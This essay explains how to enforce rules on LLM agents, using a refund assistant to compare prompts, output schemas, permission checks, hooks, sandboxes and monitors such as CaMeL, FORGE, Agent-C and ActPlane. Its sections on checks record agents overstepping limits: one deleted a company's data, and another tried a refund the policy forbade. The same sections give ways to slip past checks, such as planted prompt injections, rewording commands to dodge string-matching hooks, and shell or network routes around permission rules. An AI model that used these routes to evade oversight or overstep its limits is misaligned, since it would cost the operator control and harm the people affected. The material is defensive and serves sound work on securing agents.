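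*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ, with the sum taken over the tokens *j* in *A*

The deployer often writes the grammar as a schema, a description of which fields an output must have and what values each may take. For the refund assistant it could be:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount":  {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50},
    "message": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["amount", "message"],
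  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema is a hard control because, while it is in force, the assistant cannot produce a complete output with an amount of 80, however persuasive the customer is. The code that picks the permitted tokens reads only the schema and the output so far, and any token it does not permit has zero probability, even if the model scores it highly.

An engineer can check its assumptions. The software must apply the restriction at every token and must support numerical limits, since some tools enforce only the type of a value. The payment program must read the number in dollars. If the model reaches its token limit halfway through, the program should reject the incomplete output.

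The restriction can also make the output worse. Suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time and is about to write 80. The 8 is permitted because 8 is an acceptable amount, but the 0 is not, so the number ends there and the customer gets 8 dollars. The model gave almost no probability to a refund of 8 dollars, but the software only compares permitted tokens with each other, however unlikely they all were. Putting the `amount` field first can also hurt the output, because the model has to choose a number before it has written any explanation. The shop can avoid much of this by giving the model a permitted alternative, such as an `action` field whose values include referring the case to a manager.

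### Form and meaning

The schema guarantees the form of the output. An output can have the right form and still be wrong:

```
{"amount": 50, "message": "I've refunded 50 dollars today and
you'll receive the other 30 tomorrow."}
```

The amount is within the limit, but the message promises 80 dollars. The schema allows this because the `message` field accepts any text. The schema also doesn't check whether the output is true, so the assistant can enter 50 dollars for a lamp that arrived intact.

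The schema is also too strict, because it forbids an 80-dollar refund that a manager has approved. Code could fix that by reading the approval record and setting the maximum refund for each order before the model starts writing.

The shop can't fix the message this way as long as it is free text. It could instead have the assistant choose among fixed sentences and let code fill in the amount from the payment record. Customers would then read only the shop's own sentences, with correct figures, but the assistant could no longer answer questions the shop hadn't foreseen. If the shop keeps the free text, it can send each message through an external classifier, but false promises will still reach customers whenever the classifier misses them.

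## What do tool permissions guarantee?

An output filter works on what the assistant writes, but the shop's money moves only when the payment software carries out a tool call. A permission check at that point, such as the branch in `issue_refund`, can refuse an 80-dollar refund regardless of what was said in the conversation. Developers can put similar checks in front of any tool, and several research groups have tested them on agents that handle orders, flights and email.

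### From a proposed call to an action

When a customer talks the refund assistant into an improper refund of 80 dollars, the call goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with an order number and the amount 80.
2. The surrounding program parses the text into a function name and typed arguments.
3. Code compares the call with a policy and with any records the policy needs, such as the managers' approvals.
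4. If the policy allows the call, the program runs it. If not, the program skips the payment and adds the reason for the refusal to the conversation.
5. The model continues from the longer conversation. It may explain the refusal to the customer, ask a manager or propose a different call.

The model is involved only in the first and last steps, so a customer's message can change which calls the model proposes but not the comparison in step 3.

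Claude Code works this way for every tool it offers. A developer lists forbidden calls in a settings file, as in this shortened version of an example from Anthropic:

```
"permissions": {
  "deny": ["Bash(curl *)", "Read(./.env)"]
}
```

Claude Code can block the tool calls named in a deny list. For example, the list can name `curl` commands, which transfer data over a network and run through Bash, the shell command tool, and reads of `.env` files, which often hold passwords. Other lists name the calls that Claude Code should allow and those it should ask the user about. Anthropic specifies that Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and that the first match decides, so a broad ban overrides a narrower permission. An administrator can also put rules in managed settings, which individual users and projects cannot override.

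Developers can write a hook, usually a small script, for conditions that a list can't express. A PreToolUse hook runs after the model proposes a call and before Claude Code executes it. Anthropic gives the example of a hook against `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. If Claude proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, Claude Code first checks that the call uses the shell tool and that the command starts with `rm`. It then passes the call to the script, which finds the text `rm -rf` and returns "deny". Claude Code blocks the call and shows Claude the reason.

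If the hook script returns nothing, the call still has to pass the ordinary permission rules. According to Anthropic, the deny and ask rules apply even if the hook returns "allow". A hook can therefore make the policy stricter but can't override a deny rule.

### How a check can fail to run

The example script searches for a particular string, so it has the same weakness as a filter that looks for "$80". The command `rm -r -f` deletes the same folder but doesn't contain the string `rm -rf`.

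A hook's settings can also contain the wrong tool name. Tools from an outside server called "memory" have names such as `mcp__memory__create_entities`. If a hook's target is `mcp__memory`, Claude Code treats it as an exact name. No tool has that name, so the hook never runs. This is a silent misconfiguration like those Zhang, Piskac and colleagues described in ordinary software.

Some hooks depend on a tool that runs on another server. According to Anthropic's documentation, if that server is disconnected or returns an error, Claude Code goes ahead with the call the hook was meant to check. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a broken check would refuse the call. The shop also has to decide what `manager_approved` returns when the approval database is down. It should return "no", although customers with approved refunds will then have to wait.

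A hook can also send the call to a Claude model for a verdict. This kind of hook runs at the same point as the script, but it is a soft control.

The condition that decides whether a script should run for a particular shell command is also only best-effort, because shell commands can be hard to analyse. Anthropic advises developers to use permission rules for a hard limit.

### Other routes to the same action

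The deny rule for `.env` shows why complete mediation is difficult for an agent that can run commands. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through the shell and any program the shell starts. Different layers of software control these two routes, so a rule that covers one doesn't necessarily cover the other. An agent that can't open a password file with the Read tool may still be able to run a Python script that opens it.

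A sandbox covers both routes. It is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a program and everything it starts can use. These limits apply even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. UT Austin's slides on agent permissions distinguish sandboxes from approval rules, which determine when an agent must stop and ask.

For the refund assistant, a sandbox could block every network address except that of the shop's payment program. It couldn't enforce the 50-dollar limit, because requests for 30 and 80 dollars go to the same address. But it would stop the assistant from reaching the payment company by a route that avoids the branch.

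The shop can also close that route by limiting credentials, the keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act. The shop's payment company has probably issued a key that permits refunds of any size. If the assistant can read that key, it can skip `issue_refund` and send its own request. The shop should therefore keep the key inside the payment program and give the assistant a token that can only call `issue_refund`. An agent doesn't always need to hold a credential. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can add the credential to a web request after approving it.

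In April 2026, an AI agent deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS. The company's founder said that the agent had been given written rules that should have prevented this, and that the token it used allowed more than the token's owner knew. If this account is accurate, the token set the limit on what the agent could do, and nobody could have learned that limit by reading the rules. An owner can find the limit by listing the token's permissions, or by trying a forbidden action with an equivalent token on a test system.

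Sandboxes need the same kind of test. During 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that they had misconfigured some of their sandboxes and that models had escaped from others. These laboratories have unusual expertise in containing agents, so other organisations shouldn't assume that a sandbox works until someone has tried to make a forbidden connection from inside it.

### Controlling where untrusted text can flow

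A permission check based on a single tool call lacks some of the information it needs. Whether an agent may send an email can depend on where the email's text came from. Sending a summary of a public report is harmless, but an instruction planted in the report might have led the agent to include a confidential file.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts what a sentence planted in untrusted text can do. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text, such as the date on a receipt. Ordinary code then runs the plan, records where each value came from, and checks that record against a policy before every tool call. A planted sentence can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

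CaMeL's separation protects a user from the documents that the user's agent reads. The shop has a different problem, because the person making the request may be the attacker. If a customer asked for an unapproved 80 dollars, the first model would write its plan from that request, so the shop would still need a policy that compares the amount with 50 dollars. The separation would help more with uploaded receipts, because CaMeL would treat a claim of approval in a receipt only as data from a customer's file.

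Palumbo and colleagues apply a related idea to existing agents without redesigning them. Their monitor, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The deployer writes the policy in Datalog, a language of logical rules. One rule from the paper is

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The monitor blocks an action if the action sends something outside the organisation, untrusted text may have influenced it, and it may carry confidential data. Further rules pass the "untrusted" and "confidential" labels from each event to every event that depends on it. Because the monitor marks every possible influence, it can block harmless actions, but it doesn't have to interpret the model's reasoning.

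In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing planted instructions to send top-secret plans to an outsider. It sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a prompt against leaking data, but never did so with FORGE. It still completed a similar harmless task in all five trials with FORGE.

A larger test on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, shows that this protection can have drawbacks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

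| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools for each request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, no consequential calls once untrusted text is in the context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, separate checks on the source of each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The strictest policy blocked so much that the agent finished only a third of its harmless tasks. Checking the source of each action and argument gave similar protection and nearly doubled that share, but the share was still about 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE.

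The benchmark counts certain attempted calls as successful attacks, even when FORGE blocked them. Without these, the rates in the last two rows drop to 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks affected only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

As with Schneider's monitors, the guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give requires complete mediation and a policy that matches its author's intent. The monitor must also receive accurate information about events. An agent that opens a raw network connection outside the software libraries that FORGE monitors bypasses the monitor.

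### Rules about the order of calls

Some of a shop's rules concern the sequence of actions, such as identifying customers before showing them an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Agent-C keeps a list of every tool call so far, with its inputs and outputs. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the list and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks whether the longer list can still satisfy the rules.

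For example, the tool that shows an order can run only if the list contains a successful search for the customer's account and that account owns the order. Otherwise, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. If the model is open-weight, Agent-C can rewind to partway through the call and penalise the rejected choice. It can't do this with a commercial model, whose full next-token distribution isn't available, so it has to request a new call.

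Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an online shop and an airline. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, and two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They measured conformance, the share of runs in which the agent's tool calls obeyed the specified policy.

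| Protection | Average conformance, open-weight models | Average conformance, closed models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 80.56% |
| DynaGuard, a model that judges each call | 73.8% | not tested |
| AgentSpec, rules in code | 82.27% | not tested |
| Agent-C | 100% | 100% |

The averages count every task equally, and more than half of the tasks are ordinary shop conversations, so the averages don't show how the agents behaved under pressure. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93.0 percent of the ordinary shop tasks and 23.5 percent of the adversarial ones. In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The system prompt explicitly allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the model tried to send the money to PayPal.

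AgentSpec also runs ordinary code, yet its average was below 100 percent. In these tests, it failed to enforce some restrictions on cancelling flights and didn't always make the agent identify the customer first. A deterministic check guarantees only the rules that its language can express and its author has encoded correctly.

### What the 100 percent assumes

Agent-C's score follows from its design. It runs a call only if the solver finds the call compatible with the specification, and Kamath and colleagues prove that adding such a call to a compliant list of calls leaves the list compliant. A correct implementation should therefore score 100 percent with any model and any customer. The experiment mostly tests the implementation and how well agents work under the restriction.

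The proof rests on three assumptions. Developers must supply accurate functions for looking up facts such as an order's payment method. Only the agent's tools may change those facts while the agent is working, though in a real shop an employee might refund the same order at the same moment. The specification must also match the policy it came from.

The gift-card rule shows how a condition could fail to match the written policy. The policy allows refunds to a gift card already in the customer's account. The condition printed in the paper accepts any payment method whose label contains `gift_card`, and doesn't itself check whose card it is. Unless another check covers ownership, a refund to someone else's gift card would count as conforming.

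Agent-C can also express rules that require a later call, such as "after opening a file, close it". For these rules, it checks only that the agent could still comply. If the model stops without closing the file, the run ends with an error. Agent-C can't make the model act, just as Schneider's monitor could stop a seller but couldn't make the seller deliver.

Conformance also doesn't measure whether the customer got help. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both obeyed the policy and completed the task in 80.5 percent of the ordinary shop conversations and 43.5 percent of the airline ones, slightly higher than without Agent-C. For Qwen3-32B, the rate in the shop conversations roughly doubled, from 25.5 to 53.3 percent, but the checks raised the model's average time on ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

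### Why blocking a call can help the agent finish

An agent can get more done when software refuses some of its actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks from a later version of the same benchmark. Many of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call. For instance, the cancellation tool cancels a reservation even if the fare rules forbid it. The agent gets no error message and may report success. With GPT-4o mini, 78 percent of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error from a tool.

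In one experiment, four small checks, called gates, were placed in front of the tools that change records. Each gate reads the proposed call and the database, then allows or rejects the call with a reason. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 trials, and from 30.8 to 43.1 percent in a repetition with 750 new trials. An improper cancellation usually makes the task impossible to complete correctly, but if a gate rejects it, the reservation stays intact and the agent can try again.

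The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. All 16 runs with the gates handled this correctly, while runs without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate used the airline's records, so the customer's story did not affect its decision.

One gate made nearly all the useful blocks. It stopped 161 cancellations, all of them improper. The gate for baggage fees blocked 42 calls, but 40 of those calls were correct and should have gone through. Because that gate always gives the same verdict on the same call, it would repeat those errors every time. A shop that added a faulty rule to `issue_refund` would likewise keep refusing the same valid requests, so it should check a sample of refusals as well as a sample of payments.

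Blocking a call also doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. In one task, the same gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and it failed all five trials. In the benchmark's shop domain, where the tools already contain most of the relevant checks, the success rate on eight tasks was 62.5 percent without added gates and 57.8 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of that decline came from a programming error that made a gate reject corrected calls.

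Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The gates' explanations may also have helped the agent, apart from the blocking. Their evidence on a stronger model is thin. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though they ran the experiment only once. But Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with FORGE on the same benchmark. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on shop tasks. Gemini's success on airline tasks fell slightly with FORGE, from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

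An evaluation that scores only task success can also miss violations completely. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, a group of agents answered questions about the side effects of drugs and needed approval before consulting a government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials, and all 15 final answers were correct. With FORGE, they made none, and the answers were still all correct.

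### Three refunds of 50 dollars

The branch in `issue_refund` checks each refund separately, so three refunds of 50 dollars on the same order all pass. A persuasive customer could suggest splitting a larger refund this way, or the model could do it unprompted if a larger call failed and it tried another way to satisfy the customer.

The original branch has a similar problem with approvals. Once a manager has approved 80 dollars on an order, `manager_approved` keeps returning "yes" for that order and amount, so the assistant could pay 80 dollars twice on one approval.

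A running total fixes both faults:

```
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        return "refused: invalid amount"
    with lock(order):
        total = refunded_so_far(order) + amount
        if total > max_refund and not manager_approved(order, total):
            return "refused: needs a manager's approval"
        record_refund(order, amount)
        pay(order, amount)
```

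The manager now approves a total for the order. The first request, for 50 dollars, passes without approval. A second request for 50 dollars brings the total to 100 and needs approval. If the manager has approved a payment of 80 dollars, a second call for 80 brings the total to 160, which no manager has approved.

Each of the other additions prevents a way around the limit on total refunds. Without the first check, a call for −100 dollars would lower the recorded total, and a call for 150 would then bring it to exactly 50. The lock makes a second refund on the same order wait until the first finishes. An agent can propose several calls at once, and without the lock, two could read a total of zero before either recorded its refund. The function records a refund before paying it, so a crash between the two steps leaves the customer unpaid, and the customer will complain. If the function paid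 first, a crash would leave an unrecorded payment that the next call could repeat.

The limit also has to apply to the right total. If the code adds up refunds per order, a customer with three orders can still receive 50 dollars on each. If the shop meant 50 dollars per customer, or per customer per month, the code must add up refunds that way instead. It must also recognise when one person has opened several accounts, which is much harder.

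### Permitted calls that are still wrong

With the new function, the shop can calculate the most it can lose. If every refund passes through the check and no manager approves anything, *N* orders can produce at most 50*N* dollars in refunds, or 50,000 dollars for 1,000 orders. A second limit, on each day's total refunds, could lower the maximum to, say, 2,000 dollars a day, but valid claims would have to wait once the shop reached it.

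The guarantee doesn't stop the assistant from giving an undeserved refund within that limit, or from refunding the wrong order because the customer mistyped a number. Code can prevent some of these errors. For example, the payment program could take the customer's identity from the website's login and reject any order that belongs to someone else. But it can't tell from its records whether a lamp was broken when the customer opened the box.

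A hard check can also depend on what the customer says. One of Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules blocks bookings with extra baggage unless the customer has asked for it, which the monitor determines from the conversation. This is reasonable because the customer is the right person to ask. But if the shop checked for approval by searching the chat for a manager's message, a customer could satisfy the check by typing one. The shop's approval record prevents this because customers can't write to it.

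Permissions also have no effect on what the assistant says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

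The chatbot's reply was only text, so a check on tool calls would not have blocked it. The same could happen to the shop if the assistant promises 80 dollars and the branch then refuses to pay. A small-claims decision in one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the shop would have an angry customer with a written promise, even though it would see from its payment records that the limit had worked.

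## Which rules can be moved out of the prompt?

The branch in `issue_refund` enforces the refund limit whatever the model does, but ordinary code can enforce only some of the many other rules in a real system prompt. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, proposes a framework that helps sort them. Strict rules should be enforced with hard mechanisms, while fuzzy rules can be handled only with soft ones.

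Leaving a strict rule to a request in the prompt is a mistake, and an easy one to make because any rule can be written there. Someone who types "never delete the database" into a system prompt gets no error message, and the model usually behaves as if the rule were in force. The sentence can help a model plan sensibly, and Baracaldo doesn't object to including it, but she does object to treating it as enforcement.

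She also describes an intermediate approach, in which software splits a complicated instruction into small steps, checks the model's work after each one and has the model redo any step that fails. For instance, the shop could have the assistant draft a reply about a refund, then have code compare the amount in the draft with the payment record before sending the reply.

### Six rules for the refund assistant

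A rule is precise enough to enforce in code if two employees looking at the same records would always agree on whether the assistant had broken it. The table applies this test to six rules the shop might have.

| Rule | Definition | Firmest control available | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at most 50 dollars without a manager's approval | Strict | Permission check on the amount and the approval record | The assistant promises more than the shop will pay |
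| Show an order only to the customer who placed it | Strict | Permission check on the website login | Someone else uses the customer's login |
| Never put a card number in a reply | Strict for the usual formats | Output filter | The assistant spells the number out in words |
| Refund only items that arrived damaged | Partly strict | Permission check on delivery, then a person or a model to judge the damage | The photo shows a different lamp |
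| Be courteous | Fuzzy | Prompt, fine-tuning or external classifier | Customers and the shop disagree about what is courteous |
| Do not flatter | Fuzzy | Prompt, fine-tuning or external classifier | Training for courtesy also produces flattery |

The shop can split some rules, such as the one about damaged items. Code can confirm that the courier delivered the lamp and that the customer complained within 30 days, which leaves only the damage to judgement. The shop can also make some rules easier to enforce by changing what the assistant receives. If the order system returns only the last four digits of a card number, the assistant can't reveal the rest unless the customer types it into the chat.

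Courtesy has no such solution. A programmer could ban a list of insults, but an assistant can be rude without using any of them.

A rule enforced in code still belongs in the prompt. Without the sentence about 50 dollars, the assistant would keep proposing refunds that the branch blocks, and might promise them to customers first. But two copies of a rule can become inconsistent. If the shop raises `max_refund` to 75 and doesn't update the prompt, the assistant will refuse refunds that the payment program would allow. Code can prevent this by inserting the current value of the setting into the prompt.

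### Translating instructions into Cedar

Writing enforceable rules takes a programmer, and a long system prompt may contain dozens of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models do the translation. Their target was Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. In Cedar, the refund rule might look like this:

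```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    action == Action::"ToolCall::issue_refund" &&
    context.input.amount > 50 &&
    context.session.manager_approved == false
};
```

A policy engine is a program that checks each tool call against such rules without using a language model. The policy engine Cedar doesn't store earlier calls, so other code has to supply facts such as `manager_approved`.

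The translation runs in a loop. Ordinary code first lists the agent's tools and the values each one accepts. Gemini 3 Pro reads this list along with the system prompt and any policy documents, and writes candidate rules. Cedar's software then looks for syntax errors, references to tools that don't exist, rules that contradict each other and rules that can never apply. A second model judges whether the rules match the original prose, and both sets of comments go back to Gemini for another attempt.

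Mondl and colleagues tested the result on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Another research team had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many contained an action that the Cedar rules would block. The Cedar rules would have blocked an action in 42 of the 49 adversarial runs recorded with the hand-coded checks in place. In the other seven, the agent never tried to change a record.

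This shows that the Cedar rules forbid more than the hand-coded checks, but not that they forbid the right things. On ordinary tasks recorded under the same conditions, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Many of these blocks may have been correct, since the policy requires the user's confirmation before any change. But a single rule banning all changes would have blocked all 86. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not how much useful work an agent could still do, so the test can't distinguish a careful translation from an excessively strict one.

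### What the translation changed

The comments in the published Cedar rules show where the translation departs from the prose. In some cases, a strict test stands in for a fuzzy rule:

- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only the data it needs. The Cedar version forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time.
- The policy allows access to records only for patient care. The Cedar version checks that a field named `purpose` contains the words "patient care", but the agent fills in that field itself.
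- The policy requires the user to confirm a review of the patient's allergies before the agent orders medication. The Cedar version relies on code that searches the user's messages for words such as "allergy", "reviewed" and "none".

Mondl and colleagues left some rules out of the published set because only a classifier could judge them. These rules covered how the agent presents itself, how it reasons about a diagnosis, and its refusal of requests for patient data unrelated to care. An earlier version of one rule contradicted the policy by forbidding urgent orders even when the user had asked for one. Some of the coverage came from program code rather than prose, because Claude Opus 4.7 copied extra constraints from the other team's code.

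The published rules permit every action that no rule forbids, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. If the translation misses a rule, the agent can do what that rule should have prevented.

Cedar's software can't detect these errors because each faulty rule is valid Cedar. The model that compares the rules with the prose might catch them, but it is a soft control. A translation error is still easier to deal with than a model's lapse in conversation, because the translation happens once, before any customer arrives. An employee can read the rules, test them with refunds of $50 and $51, and correct them. After that, nothing a customer says can change how the policy engine applies the rules.

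### ActPlane

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked how many written rules software could enforce. They collected the instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, from 64 popular programming projects, found 1,361 rules for agents, and sorted them by what software would have to observe to check each one.

| What a check would have to observe | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
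| Only the agent's reasoning or communication | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one programming keyword to another |
| A single action | 29% | Never push directly to the main version |
| Several actions, or the path that data takes | 16% | Run all the tests before committing a change |

Software could therefore observe violations of 83 percent of the rules. But 74 percent of those rules left out information that a check would need. For example, "Run all the tests" doesn't give the command that runs them, and whether an action violates "not without approval" depends on what the user has approved so far. These rules come from programming projects, and a system prompt for customer service probably has a larger share of rules about tone.

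Zheng and colleagues therefore let an agent write the precise rules, since it can read the project and find the missing details. Their system, ActPlane, enforces the rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts programs and opens files for all other software. A rule such as `kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0` stops the agent from committing a change before the tests have passed. It works even if the agent hides the commit inside a script, where a check on tool calls would miss it. An agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken any that were in place before it started, so only the earlier rules limit an agent that has turned against its instructions.

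GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules about actions into code that ActPlane accepted, for about 3 cents each. But accepted code can still express the wrong rule. In a separate test with 38 rules that Claude Opus 4.6 had translated, ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of 114 violations. The three other methods tested, including a model that judged each tool call, detected 34 to 40 percent. ActPlane missed violations when the translated rules were too narrow, and overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 cases in which it interfered with permitted work.

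Zheng and colleagues then showed the translating model the violations it had missed and let it revise its rules once. Detection rose to 94.7 percent. They tested the revised rules on the same recordings the model had just learned from, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the rules would detect new violations.

The agent's response also depended on the message ActPlane returned. When the message gave the reason for a block, the agent went on to comply after 97.7 percent of detected violations, compared with 31.4 percent when the message only refused. A shop that writes "refused: needs a manager's approval" instead of "error" can therefore expect fewer attempts to get the money out another way.

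Agents without ActPlane acted unsafely in 106 of 361 workplace tasks that invited unsafe actions. Rules generated from the task descriptions prevented 78 of these cases. The rules also triggered on 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had already handled safely. With up to 100 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed the tested workloads by at most 8.4 percent.

### Dijkstra's case for formal languages

Computer scientists argued about instructions in ordinary language long before language models existed. Edsger Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979) discusses the common complaint that computers obey even obviously mistaken instructions. Some people hoped for machines that would understand their native language and take over more of the work.

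Dijkstra doubted that this would make life easier. People and machines have to communicate through a shared interface, and a vague one can create more work for both. He preferred a narrow interface, a language with few permitted forms and exact rules for using them. He called formal texts "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense". He thought ordinary language feels natural because it lets people make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

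The refund rule illustrates his point. The sentence in the prompt doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each payment, each order or each customer, and the shop may not notice until a programmer has to choose one to write the running total in `issue_refund`.

Dijkstra also guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in ordinary language, computer science would consist mainly of attempts to get from ordinary language to a well-defined formal system. The translations into Cedar and ActPlane are such attempts, and their errors fit his expectation that the work would be hard.

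Dijkstra's objection has less force for rules that have no formal version, so it applies much more to the refund limit than to courtesy. Baracaldo points out that language models can apply fuzzy policies that no machine could enforce before. In 1979, a shop that wanted courteous replies had to hire courteous people. A prompt that makes an assistant courteous in 98 percent of conversations is an imperfect control, but there was no formal rule for it to replace.

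### Who gets hard enforcement

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products in use as of April 2026, along with 59 papers and 26 security add-ons. The products had 14 policy layers, which are separate places where someone can write rules for the agent. Five of the 14, including CLAUDE.md, relied on the model itself to follow the rules. None of the academic proposals in the survey worked this way.

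The count of five is approximate. Wang and colleagues name four examples, but their table of the 14 layers omits two of them: the planning instructions in the programming agent Devin and the instructions inside agents' "skills". They also relied on public documentation, so they may have missed checks that companies don't describe.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the people with the least technical skill get the weakest enforcement. End users mostly write rules in plain language, which the product passes to the model. Developers write configuration files and scripts, which ordinary code applies. Administrators and security specialists can use the operating system's own restrictions. An end user who wants a hard limit would first have to learn a developer's tools.

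The survey itself includes exceptions. It attributes four of the 14 layers to end users, and two of them, Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, are hard controls. In both, the user picks from a fixed set of options instead of writing freely. A shop owner who can't program could likewise enter 50 in a box labelled "maximum refund without approval", if the company that sells the assistant provides one.

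Automatic translation might help people write their own rules, but they would need a way to check the result. Wang and colleagues cite a test of AgentSpec in which a model generated only 70.96 percent of the rules it should have. A shop owner who can't read the code wouldn't know which rules were missing.

### The five controls compared

The table sets the system prompt beside the four other controls.

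| Control | What it can express | What it guarantees | Assumptions | How it fails | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any rule that people can put into words | Nothing | None that would produce a guarantee | Other text in the conversation outweighs the rule | Tokens in every reply, and new tests after each edit |
| Fine-tuning | Any behaviour that examples can show | Nothing | None that would produce a guarantee | Unfamiliar messages get past the training, and other behaviour may get worse | Training and testing for each new rule or model |
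| External classifier | Any judgement of text that examples can show | At best, a limit on the average miss rate | New violations resemble the collected ones | It misses reworded violations and blocks acceptable messages | Extra computing, and staff time for blocked messages |
| Output filter | Exact patterns and formats | No text that breaks the coded pattern gets through | All output passes through a correct filter | The same meaning appears in other words, or false content has the right form | Delayed replies, and worse answers if the format is too tight |
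| Permission check | Conditions on actions and recorded facts | No action that breaks the coded rule takes place | Every action passes through the check, the records are accurate and the code matches the intended rule | An action takes another route, or the rule has a gap | Programming, record-keeping and managers' time |

The demand on managers' time can be the largest of these burdens. Wang and colleagues describe users of programming agents who receive dozens of approval requests during one task and start accepting them without reading. If the shop's manager has to approve 200 refunds a day, the branch will still refuse every refund without an approval, but the manager may approve claims without reading them. Raising the limit to 75 dollars could make the system safer if it leaves few enough requests for the manager to read.

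Baracaldo recommends combining several controls but warns against counting one model as two layers of defence. A model with a strict prompt and extra fine-tuning is still one layer, because a message that gets past the model defeats both. She also advises against using a model to guard itself.

### Hard limits first, or better models?

Baracaldo and Mondl and colleagues would put hard limits first and use prompts for what remains. The opposing view is that models are improving so quickly that prompts will soon be reliable enough for most purposes. Wang and colleagues discuss a version of this view as an objection to their own position.

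There is a good case for keeping rules in the prompt. The best models of 2026 obey system prompts far more often than those tested in 2025, and GPT 5.4 kept to the permitted tool values in every scenario that McCauley and colleagues tried. Formal rules also contain errors, as the translations into Cedar and ActPlane show, and they cover only the cases their writers anticipated. If the shop introduces store credit and nobody updates the code that enforces the refund rule, a capable model that has read the rule may see that it should apply to store credit too.

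Suppose customers make 20,000 improper requests a year, for 80 dollars each. If the model follows the rule 99.9 percent of the time, the shop loses about 1,600 dollars a year, and a check that takes a programmer an afternoon to write is well worth having. At 99.9999 percent, the expected loss is 1.60 dollars a year. By this calculation, a good enough model would make the check unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues reply that two problems would remain however capable models became. The first is that no model can work out a preference the user never stated. This is true, but code lacks the same information, so it is a reason to ask people. The second is that a model guarding another model can fall to the same attack. They argue that greater capability doesn't remove this weakness, but they don't measure whether it reduces it. In the tests of GPT-5-Mini, training cut the success rate of human attackers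 by about two thirds but didn't stop them.

A stronger reply is that the calculation uses an average over requests like those in the tests, but customers who find wording that works can reuse it and share it. The prompt also doesn't cap the size of the loss, so one failure could cost 80 dollars or 8,000. The branch limits the loss on each order without requiring an estimate of how customers will behave, and it takes little work to write, so there is still reason to have it even with better models.

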